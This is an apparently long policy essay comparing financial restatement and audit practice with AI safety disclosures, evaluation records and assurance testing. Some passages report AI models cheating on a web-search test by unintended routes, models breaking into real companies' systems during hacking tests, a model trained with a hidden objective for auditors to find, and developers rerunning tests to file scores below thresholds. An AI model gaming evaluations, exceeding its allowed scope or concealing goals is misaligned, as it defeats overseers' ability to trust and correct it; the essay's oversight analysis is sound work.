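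| Test version | Virology test, version 3, 200 questions | Whether an easier test explains a higher score |
| Date | March 9, 2027 | Whether testing came before release |
| Attempts | One per question | Whether the model had several chances |
| Tools allowed | Web search, no program execution | What the model could do for itself |
| Safeguards | Off | Whether a low score means inability or refusal |
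| Score | 124 of 200, or 62% | How far the model is from the threshold |
| Uncertainty | 55% to 69%, at 95% confidence | Whether the true score could be over the threshold |
| Threshold | 65%, framework version 2 | Whether the developer moved the limit |
| Evaluator | Developer's own staff | Who had an interest in the result |

The range covers only the uncertainty from using 200 questions and not thousands, not any doubt about the test itself.

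Software could confirm that 124 out of 200 is 62%, that the test came before the release date and that no field is empty. Developers will need custom fields, such as the number of agents that worked together, for new kinds of test. They should have to define each custom field and link it to the nearest standard field, as companies do in the EU.

In 2024, nine US financial agencies proposed common identifiers for companies and financial products so that they could combine their data. AI regulators would similarly need a common identifier for each model version. Without one, software might treat the "5.1" in one filing and the "5.1 preview" in another as different models.

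### Three checks a regulator could run

A regulator could look for scores that cluster just below danger thresholds, as the false pollution readings did in Gujarat. Suppose 40 results fall within 10 points below their thresholds. If they were spread evenly, about eight would be within 2 points of the threshold, and 18 or more would fall there by chance only about once in 3,000 times. The cause could be innocent, such as developers halting training when a model nears the threshold, so the regulator should ask for the test logs before accusing anyone.

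Regulators can also compare the tests for one release with those for the next. If version 5.0 had records for 14 tests and version 5.1 has records for only 12 of them, software can list the two that are missing. A developer may have a good reason to drop a test that nearly every model now passes. Dropping a test would need more explanation if version 5.0 had scored 64% on it, one point below the threshold.

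Software could also compare what a developer tells different regulators. Suppose a transparency report in California gives the virology score as 62%, and the Model Report to the EU's AI Office gives 71%. Both scores may be correct if the European record shows five attempts and the Californian one shows a single attempt. But if every other field matches, one of the scores is probably wrong.

The AI Office could easily run this check because it receives the confidential EU reports and can read the public American ones. The American agencies don't receive the EU reports. Conflicts between state and federal filings would be easier to find if both governments required them, but the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new disclosure duties about catastrophic risk, so there might be little to compare.

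### Few filers, changing tests and sensitive results

The SEC can look for odd patterns among thousands of companies, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers. Suppose each has five results in the 10 points below a threshold. By chance alone, there is about a 51% probability that at least one developer will have three or more of its five in the top 2 points. A regulator that investigated every such case would often be investigating a coincidence. It would do better to use software mainly to find gaps and contradictions.

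The small number of developers makes the cost easier to justify. Even if tagging cost each developer ten times the top estimate for a large public company, 12 developers would pay a total of $3.6 million a year.

Safety tests also change much faster than EPS. The Stanford researchers could compare 1980 with 2013, but a virology test may be useless after two years because models answer nearly everything correctly. Developers could run the old and new tests on the same model so that regulators can see how the scores relate. That would preserve some of the trend, though results from a single model are weak evidence for how to convert scores from one test to the other.

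Some results are too sensitive to publish. For these, the public record could show "withheld" and the reason, while the regulator receives the full entry. Storing all the full entries in one place creates a risk of theft. Hackers broke into EDGAR in 2016 and stole unpublished earnings reports, which traders used to make more than $4 million. A database of how safeguards fail could be worth much more to an attacker, so the regulator may need to leave the most dangerous details on the developer's premises and inspect them there.

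Developers will also learn what the checks look for. AlixPartners advises companies to test their own past EPS for missing 4s, since the SEC may well do the same. Companies can use that advice to find bad rounding habits, or to disguise them by leaving in a few 4s when they don't need to round up to meet a forecast. A developer could similarly rerun a test until the result fell from 64% to 59%, then file a complete and consistent record of only the last run. The regulator can keep some of its checks secret and change them often, but an auditor would still have to compare the filed records with the computing logs to find the earlier runs.

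## Correcting a disclosure that proves wrong

An auditor may find unreported test runs in a developer's computing logs months after customers and regulators began relying on the published report. Public companies have the same problem when someone finds a mistake in last year's accounts. Securities rules determine whom the company must warn, how quickly, and whose pay it must take back.

### Errors and changed estimates

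Suppose the software company discovers in May that its customer couldn't use the service until November 1, and that an email in the contract file gave that date. It should have recorded $200,000 last year instead of $300,000. Under US accounting standards this is an error, and the company has to correct the old figure, because it overlooked a fact that existed when it prepared the accounts.

Suppose a large local employer closes in May, and a bank that set aside $200 million for bad loans now expects to lose $250 million. If the first figure was reasonable when the bank published it, this is a change in estimate. The bank records the extra $50 million this year and does not revise last year's accounts. But if the employer announced the closure before year-end and the bank's staff missed it, the bank made an error.

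When a company finds an error, it judges whether the error is material. The $100,000 overstatement reaches the software company's materiality threshold, so the company must reissue last year's accounts. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement.

A "little r" restatement is less visible. Suppose the company had instead overstated its profit by $40,000 in each of the past two years, when it earned $2 million a year. Neither the yearly errors nor their total was material. This year profit has fallen to $1 million, so the materiality threshold is about $50,000, and putting the full $80,000 correction into this year's figures would distort them. The company therefore corrects the earlier years' figures when it presents them for comparison in its next annual report.

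| | Big R | Little r | Adjustment to this year's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Error is material to the old accounts | Error is immaterial to the old accounts, but correcting it all this year would be material | Error is immaterial either way |
| Where the correction appears | Reissued accounts | Past years' columns in the next report | This year's figures |
| Warning within four business days | Yes | No | No |
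| SEC's 2022 rule on executive pay | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |

The warning goes on Form 8-K, which companies use for urgent news. Mayer Brown (2024) explains that Item 4.02 of the form covers past accounts that the company or its auditor has judged unreliable. The company must name the periods affected and briefly describe the facts, but the corrected accounts can follow months later. The four days run from the decision that investors should no longer rely on the accounts, not from the discovery of the error, so a slow investigation delays the warning.

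### Taking back executives' pay

Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies when misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonus, incentive pay or share awards they received in the 12 months after the company published the wrong accounts, plus any profit from selling its shares in that time. This applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million although the SEC had not accused him of wrongdoing. Only the SEC can enforce the section.

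The SEC's 2022 rule makes listed companies recover the money themselves. It covers all executive officers and the three years before the restatement, and National Law Review notes that it applies to both kinds of restatement, regardless of whether the error came from a mistake or misconduct. Executives repay only the excess. If the software company's chief executive gets 10% of profit as a bonus and the restatement cuts profit from $2 million to $1.9 million, she repays $10,000. Under section 304 she could lose the whole $200,000 bonus.

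### How often companies restate, and how quietly

Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counts 391 restatements in 2025, down from 477 the year before and the second-lowest total in 20 years. Big R restatements ran at around 3% a year from 2005 to 2024, according to the PCAOB (2025). Just under 30% of them followed a change of auditor in the previous year, compared with a normal auditor turnover rate of 11%. A new auditor may notice errors the old one missed, though troubled companies also change auditors more often.

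Little r restatements, the quieter kind, rose from about 35% of the total in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020, according to Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant. The trend then reversed for a while. In the study of 2013 to 2022 that Mayer Brown summarises, the Big R share fell from 28% to 18% over the first seven years, then rose to 38% in 2022. Much of the reversal came from SPACs, shell companies that raise money to buy a private business. Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements* attributes a surge in 2021 mainly to regulatory guidance that particularly affected SPACs. SPACs filed more than 1,000 restatements that year and 13 in 2025.

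Serious restatements are expensive. Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz (2004) studied 403 announcements from 1995 to 1999 and found that share prices fell by about 9% over two days, and by about 20% in cases of fraud. Average falls were smaller in later years, when more of the errors were minor. Lawsuits add to the cost, although Accounting Today's *Accounting-related class actions plunge to record low* (2026) reports that investors filed 34 accounting class actions in 2025, down from 57.

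Managers therefore have good reasons to call an error immaterial, and they are unlikely to face a challenge. Intelligize's *Companies Less Likely to Do “Big R” Financial Restatements* cites a study finding that the SEC questioned only 116 of more than 2,700 errors that companies had treated as minor between 2009 and 2015. In an experiment Jonathan Pyzoha published in 2015, financial executives were less willing to reissue accounts when a clawback put more of their pay at risk, though a strong auditor reduced the effect.

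This evidence suggests that companies will avoid the more serious label if penalties attach only to it, though it doesn't prove that most little r restatements are disguised Big R ones. The 2022 rule sensibly treats both kinds alike, but executives can still escape it if the company classes the correction as an adjustment to the current year's figures.

### Corrections that AI developers have made

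Most documented corrections to safety reports come from Anthropic, probably because it publishes changelogs rather than because it makes more mistakes. Its system cards, the reports it releases with new models, often open with a dated list of changes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 contains one of the better corrections. After release, an improved cheating detector found nine more questions on a web-search test that the model had solved by an unintended route. Anthropic marked those answers wrong, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%, and disclosed that it had rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to say that it had trained the model on a puzzle benchmark's public test questions as well as its training questions, though the published scores came from a separate set.

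Changelogs also let readers judge whether a correction was made in good faith. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that the new phrase matched its original wording, and readers could check because the changelog entry quoted both versions. But a changelog covers only one document. For example, Anthropic corrected wrong numbers in its Claude 4 card on September 2, 2025, four weeks after the right ones had appeared elsewhere.

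OpenAI marked an update to its GPT-5.5 card with a dated sentence (OpenAI, 2026), but it was less open about changes to its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post from September 3 and found that Astra's hallucination rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2%. It later returned to 4.2%. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had its score on a hacking test raised from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes to give its best estimate of each model's performance, and that it might restore the 5.5% because the higher score used a reasoning level customers couldn't buy. Both scores could be accurate, but without a changelog, readers of the post couldn't tell what had changed.

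Two larger corrections concern safety judgements. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report revised its February rating from "very low" to "low". In February, Anthropic had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate the model's answers. For 11 months, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the biological-weapons filters on those platforms and the logging that would have revealed the gap. Anthropic searched the affected conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. The revision is close to a Big R restatement, because the gap already existed in February.

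The other correction concerns Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mainly blamed the test setup, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after closer analysis suggested that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

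Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set that staff found in August while gathering files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The July post came out four business days after Anthropic identified the first three incidents, which would have met the deadline in Item 4.02. Most of the facts in the post held up, but its explanation did not, so an early warning should report facts and leave causes for later.

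### What the AI laws require

Laws in California, New York and Illinois penalise some false statements, but none appears to require a developer to correct a transparency report that it published in good faith and later found to be wrong.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would let developers amend incident reports, but its section on transparency reports does not require developers to correct those reports. Because the bill bans only knowing inaccuracies, a developer that published a wrong score in March and discovered the error in April could argue that it had broken no rule, even if it left the report online.

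The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. The Code's examples include inaccurate assessments and major improvements in testing methods, so the requirement covers both errors and outdated results. Signatories must also add a changelog, but the update goes to the AI Office, and customers may never see it.

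A developer that sells shares to the public may also have a duty to correct what it told investors. Some American courts require a company to correct a statement that was false when it was made, even if nobody knew at the time. They are much less willing to require an update when later events make a true statement misleading.

### A hacking score that was too low

Suppose a developer's transparency report gives Model M a score of 28% on a hacking test, for solving 56 of 200 tasks. The framework requires stronger safeguards at 35%, so the developer releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. On Monday, April 26, 2027, an engineer testing the next model notices that a tool crashes on 60 of the tasks. The logs from Model M's test show the same crash, and Model M solved none of those 60 tasks.

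The model solved 56 of the other 140 tasks, or 40%. If its success rate on the missing 60 is similar, its true score is over the limit. The error is material because correcting it would change which safeguards the framework requires. The developer preserves the logs and tells its auditor and regulators the same day.

The developer should also apply the stronger safeguards at once, before it knows the exact score. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a precedent, in which the company paused internal access to a model after limited use revealed failures that its tests had missed, and then built new tests.

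By Friday, April 30, the developer publishes a warning that readers should not rely on the hacking score. The warning gives the number of affected tasks, the likely direction of the error and a date for new results. The deadline for this warning should run from when the developer has good reason to think the score is wrong, unlike the deadline in Item 4.02. Waiting for an investigation to finish is riskier for the public than for investors, because the model is already in use and may need safeguards. If the warning would help attackers, the regulator could allow a short delay while the developer adds safeguards.

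Next, the developer repairs the tool and confirms that it works on tasks with known solutions. The developer then reruns all 200 tasks on the same version of the model, with the same number of attempts and reasoning level. Changing those settings too would mix a correction with a new experiment, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone outside the original team checks the result, which is 83 of 200, or 41.5%. The developer also reruns the test on older models, because the same crash may have lowered their scores.

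The corrected report shows 28% and 41.5% side by side, with the cause of the error, the dates and the decision that changed. The executives who certified the first report also sign the new one. The old version stays online with a notice at the top. METR (2026) similarly published the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences.

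The developer then writes to everyone it knows relied on the old score, including business customers, regulators in other countries and evaluators who cited it. The auditor also has to reconsider its opinion. In financial reporting, an auditor who learns of such an error asks the client to tell investors, and if the client refuses, the auditor tells the regulators.

The last step is to find out why nobody noticed 60 identical crashes. The developer had no check that the tools worked before it scored the answers, which is probably a material weakness. It could add a few tasks that any recent model can solve and reject the whole run if the model fails them. It should also look for the same gap in its other tests. After finding its missing filters, Anthropic concluded that similar problems had become more likely.

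### When better methods overtake a correct result

Suppose that in September outside researchers connect Model M to a new set of tools, and it solves 55% of the same tasks. The 41.5% score is still correct for the original setup, so the developer has no error to correct. But a customer would now be wrong to read 41.5% as the most the model can do.

METR has revised its time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete half the time, both to improve its method and to correct a mistake. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, which improved the method but did not mean the older estimates were errors. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut its results for recent models by up to 20%. A reader who saw only the new numbers could not tell which revision improved the method and which corrected a mistake.

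The developer should therefore add the 55% as a new result with its own date and leave the old one in place. Anthropic (2026) similarly listed corrected mistakes separately from changes to the model's safeguards in the changelog for Claude Fable 5. If the developer knew about the researchers' tools in March but didn't try them, the case is more like that of the bank that missed the employer's announcement.

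When an accounting estimate changes, companies don't restate last year's figures, because investors can read this year's. Safety reports need a stronger rule, because a model is equally dangerous whether the earlier disclosure was wrong because of a developer's mistake or because of a later discovery by researchers. Any new result that crosses a threshold should therefore trigger the same warning and safeguards. The distinction between an error and a changed estimate should affect only how the developer labels the correction and whether anyone deserves blame.

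### Penalties and candour

Anthropic disclosed the missing filters partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gap. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If a regulator had fined Anthropic for the February rating, other developers would have had one more reason not to search 133 million old conversations.

Removing all penalties, however, would let a developer test carelessly, release a model on a flattering score, and correct the score two months later, after making its sales. A regulator could instead waive the penalty for an honest error if the developer warns readers on time, and fine the developer for each day it knowingly delays the warning. The regulator would also have to avoid treating the number of corrections as a measure of bad testing, since a developer that never looks for errors will report none.

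A company could discourage carelessness by recovering pay, without accusing anyone of misconduct. Suppose the head of product received $100,000 for launching Model M by the end of March. With the correct score, the launch would have had to wait until May for stronger safeguards. Under a rule like the one the SEC adopted in 2022, the head of product would have to return the bonus, even if nobody could have known about the crash.

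## Judging whether an assurance system works

Corrected reports show only the errors that somebody found. To judge an assurance system, we also need to know how many false reports got through. The PCAOB's deficiency rate doesn't tell us, because it measures how often auditors gathered too little evidence, not how often the accounts were wrong. Economists' best estimate for large American companies is that most fraud goes undetected.

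### How much fraud stays hidden

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) treats the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. After Enron failed, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts. Journalists, analysts and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were suspicious too, so these companies got more scrutiny than companies with other auditors.

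Suppose the extra scrutiny exposed fraud at 6% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 2% of other companies. If both groups committed fraud at the same rate and the extra scrutiny found every case, the true rate was 6% in both, and ordinary scrutiny found one case in three.

The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. It counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The estimated detection rate ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the definition of fraud. The best estimate was 33%, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%.

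In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by a detection rate of 33% gives the study's main estimate, that about 10% of them commit such fraud each year. Using the 47% detection rate for securities fraud alone would lower the estimate to about 7%. Dyck and colleagues prefer 33% because the extra scrutiny was less likely to expose frauds outside the accounts, such as price fixing.

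The method overstates hidden fraud if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies to begin with. The study found them no worse on eight measures for 1998 to 2000. From 2004 to 2006, once the suspicion had faded, the two groups' discovery rates did not differ significantly. The extra scrutiny surely missed some frauds, so even more fraud stays hidden than the study estimates.

A harder problem is that "fraud" here means alleged misconduct. The lawsuits ended in settlements, so no court decided whether anyone intended to deceive. Nervous new auditors may also have treated some doubtful accounting as wrongdoing. One-third is a reasonable rough figure, but it shouldn't be relied on to the nearest ten percentage points.

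### Who finds it

An earlier paper by the same three economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), traced how 216 alleged frauds at large companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own leadership exposed the fraud. Auditors exposed only 10.5% of these. Employees accounted for 17%, short sellers for 14.5%, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, and the SEC for 7%.

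The share of frauds that auditors detected rose from 6% to 24% after Enron and WorldCom, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The rise is encouraging, but it is based on few cases, since auditors detected only 16 of the 152 frauds (10.5%). The figures also leave out any fraud that an auditor stopped before the company published its accounts.

Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way. Employees who exposed a fraud fared worse; in 82% of cases with a named employee, that person alleged dismissal, pressure to leave or a significant change in duties.

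Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and such cases are common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The study found no sign that the whistleblower protections in Sarbanes-Oxley had any effect. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it offers them no reward, so it may not produce many reports either.

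### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company that reported large revenues from partner firms in Asia. It claimed that a trustee held much of the resulting cash in bank accounts. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, audited Wirecard for a decade.

Wirecard said it had up to €1 billion in cash at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, but from 2016 to 2018 EY did not check this directly with the bank. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. A senior auditor at a rival firm, quoted in Fortune (2020), called confirming bank balances "equivalent to day-one training at audit school".

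EY received confirmations of Wirecard's balances through a trustee, Citadelle. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, told judges in Munich that he had forged bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name, which Citadelle then sent to EY (The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023)). An investigator for the German parliament found that EY had also missed warning signs and accepted executives' verbal assurances on key questions, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

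Wirecard's fraud came out mainly through a whistleblower and the press. In 2019 the Financial Times published allegations based on documents from a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore. In response, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned new bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against the journalists. After further articles, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG for a special audit, which could not verify the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018, according to Silicon Canals. In June 2020 two banks in the Philippines, where €1.9 billion had supposedly moved, disowned the documents that Wirecard relied on. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency days later.

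EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving several parties, which is partly fair, but a letter to OCBC would have bypassed the forgers. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* reports that Germany's audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new "public interest" clients for two years. The former chief executive, Markus Braun, says a colleague deceived him. A court is due to rule on January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026), more than six years after the collapse.

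An AI auditor could make EY's mistake by relying on the developer's staff to pass along an outside evaluator's results. The auditor should get those results directly from the evaluator and computing records directly from the cloud provider.

### What the public expects of an audit

Many investors assumed that EY's approval meant the money was there. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors promise or deliver the "expectation gap". The head of one of the four largest audit firms, quoted by Dyck and colleagues, complained that investors take an audit as assurance of a company's financial health. He described an audit as an attestation that the accounts are accurate, based on information from the company.

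Brenda Porter's 1993 survey in New Zealand suggests that misunderstanding explains only part of the audit expectation gap, though auditors tend to treat it as the whole explanation. She attributed about a third of the gap to unreasonable expectations, half to standards that required too little of auditors, and the rest to auditors who fell short of the standards. Wirecard mostly belongs in the last group, because it is reasonable to expect an auditor to check with the bank.

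A regulator could cheaply measure the gap between what readers think an AI audit covered and what it actually covered. It could show an audit opinion to a few hundred readers and ask whether the auditor had tested the model's safety. If most said yes but the audit covered only compliance with a framework, the opinion's wording would need to change.

The British accounting professor Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can reassure people while revealing little about what they are supposed to check. Outsiders can't observe how good an audit is, so they judge it by its procedures. Auditors increasingly examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work, and the organisation learns to produce the records that auditors want. When an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing and seldom ask whether auditing works.

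A developer could fit Power's description by keeping perfect sign-off sheets for a virology test that measures nothing useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly worries that badly designed assessment could ["do more to protect AI companies than people"]. But Power doesn't show that audits must end up this way. In Gujarat, the same auditors reported far more truthfully once their incentives changed.

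### Fraud that never happens

Defenders of auditing reply that its main benefit is preventing fraud, which doesn't show up in lists of detected frauds. A finance chief who expects the auditor to check the balance with the bank may never report cash that doesn't exist. Dyck and colleagues accept in their 2009 paper that their data do not measure prevention.

The reply is convenient for auditors because it could excuse any detection rate, so it needs separate evidence. Some of the best comes from a 2007 study in Indonesia, in which the economist Benjamin Olken told randomly chosen villages that government auditors would certainly examine their road projects. The usual chance was about 4%. Engineers then dug up samples of the roads to estimate their actual cost. The threat of an audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Some abuse continued, and some villages gave more project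 jobs to officials' relatives, which is harder for an auditor to object to.

Evidence from company accounts is weaker. Simi Kedia and Shiva Rajgopal found in 2011 that companies closer to SEC offices were less likely to have to restate their accounts. This is consistent with the SEC deterring misreporting, but companies near its offices may differ in other ways.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would pay for itself if it prevented around one fraud in ten. Dyck and colleagues put the yearly cost of fraud at $254 billion in 2004, compared with about $20 billion for complying with the act. These figures don't show whether it has prevented that much fraud.

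### Four tests for AI assurance

An AI assurance system could include ways to measure its failures from the start. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of how good the audits are. It would be better for a regulator to run these assessments, since a developer might stop paying for research that embarrasses its auditor.

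| Test | Result that would count as failure | Time to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Auditors find clearly fewer than their audit plans assume | Months |
| Repeat audits by a second team | The first team missed most material errors, or its conclusions were consistently kinder | About a year |
| Comparison with later incidents | Clean opinions predict no fewer incidents, or auditors overlooked evidence they could have seen | Five years or more for small incidents |
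| Share of adverse opinions | No adverse or qualified opinion, and no correction at an auditor's request, in 36 audits | About three years |

The quickest way to test an assurance system is to plant errors and see whether auditors find them. A regulator could work with a few of a developer's senior staff to change a score, remove a test from the report or forge a letter from an outside evaluator, then correct the file before publication. In 2015, undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Counting confiscated items would not have revealed this failure.

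Suppose a regulator plants five errors at each of 12 developers and the auditors find 45 of the 60. Their detection rate is 75%, with a plausible range of about 62% to 85%. In the earlier example of audit risk, the auditor needed an 87.5% chance of finding a material error, so these auditors would have fallen short of their own standard.

Researchers can plant faults in a model too. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but couldn't see its weights or training data, did not. All such tests are limited to faults that somebody thought to plant.

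Repeat audits can find faults that nobody planted. They deliberately recreate the scrutiny that Andersen's clients happened to receive. Suppose the first team finds six material errors, and a second team, working without seeing the first team's results, finds 12, including four of the same ones. The first team therefore caught a third of the errors the second team found. If it caught a third of all errors, there were 18 in total. The two teams found 14 of them between them and missed four. The true total is probably higher, because teams with similar training tend to miss the same things.

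The direction of disagreement also matters. If two teams disagree on ten files and the first was more lenient toward the developer in at least nine of them, chance is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce such a result only about 1% of the time.

The most natural test is to compare opinions with later incidents, but it is also the slowest. Suppose ten developers get clean opinions each year and two get qualified ones. After five years, incidents have followed 12 of the 50 clean opinions and five of the ten qualified ones. The qualified developers look twice as risky, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. A regulator would learn more by checking, for each incident, whether evidence of the problem was available at the time of the audit. It should also record who found each false disclosure, because auditors are doing no better than the accountants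 of the 1990s if employees and journalists keep finding them first.

The share of adverse opinions is hard to interpret. If 10% of the developers' reports were materially wrong, as the estimate for corporate fraud might suggest, 36 correct audits would all be clean only about 2% of the time. An unbroken run of clean opinions should therefore make a regulator suspicious. But a good auditor may get errors fixed before giving an opinion, so the count has to include those corrections. No one should set a target for adverse opinions, because auditors could meet it with trivial complaints.

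### When catching one in three is not enough

Shareholders can tolerate a poor detection rate because they can spread their money across many companies. An investor with 1% of her savings in Wirecard lost at most that 1%. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud destroys 1.6% of the value of American public companies each year, about $830 billion in 2021, but a diversified investor still usually makes a profit.

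Investors' recovery of their money is less reliable. *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) reports that Wirecard's collapse caused about €24 billion in damage, and MOZ's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reports that 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing. In October 2026, Germany's highest civil court ended the investors' test case against EY, though their lawyers want to resume individual lawsuits (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026).

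A false AI safety disclosure can contribute to harm that diversification can't reduce and compensation can't undo, such as deaths in a pandemic. Discovering it late is also worse than discovering accounting fraud late. When journalists exposed Wirecard after several years, investors at least stopped buying its shares, but finding a false safety report after a model has helped someone release a pathogen is too late to prevent the release.

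Suppose each of 12 developers has a 2% chance each year of publishing a report that hides a flaw serious enough to allow a catastrophe. If auditors catch a third of these reports, one gets through about every six years. If they catch 90%, one gets through about every 42 years. Most such flaws might never lead to disaster, but one every 42 years is still uncomfortably often, and no financial audit system has been shown to catch 90% of frauds.

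Not every safety claim needs that standard. If a developer overstates a coding score, customers may waste some money, and catching one such error in three might be tolerable. A regulator could reserve planted errors and repeat audits for the few claims that, if false, would allow the release of a dangerous model, such as a result just below a biological-weapons threshold. For those claims, it should also require safeguards that still work when the report is wrong and the auditor misses the error.
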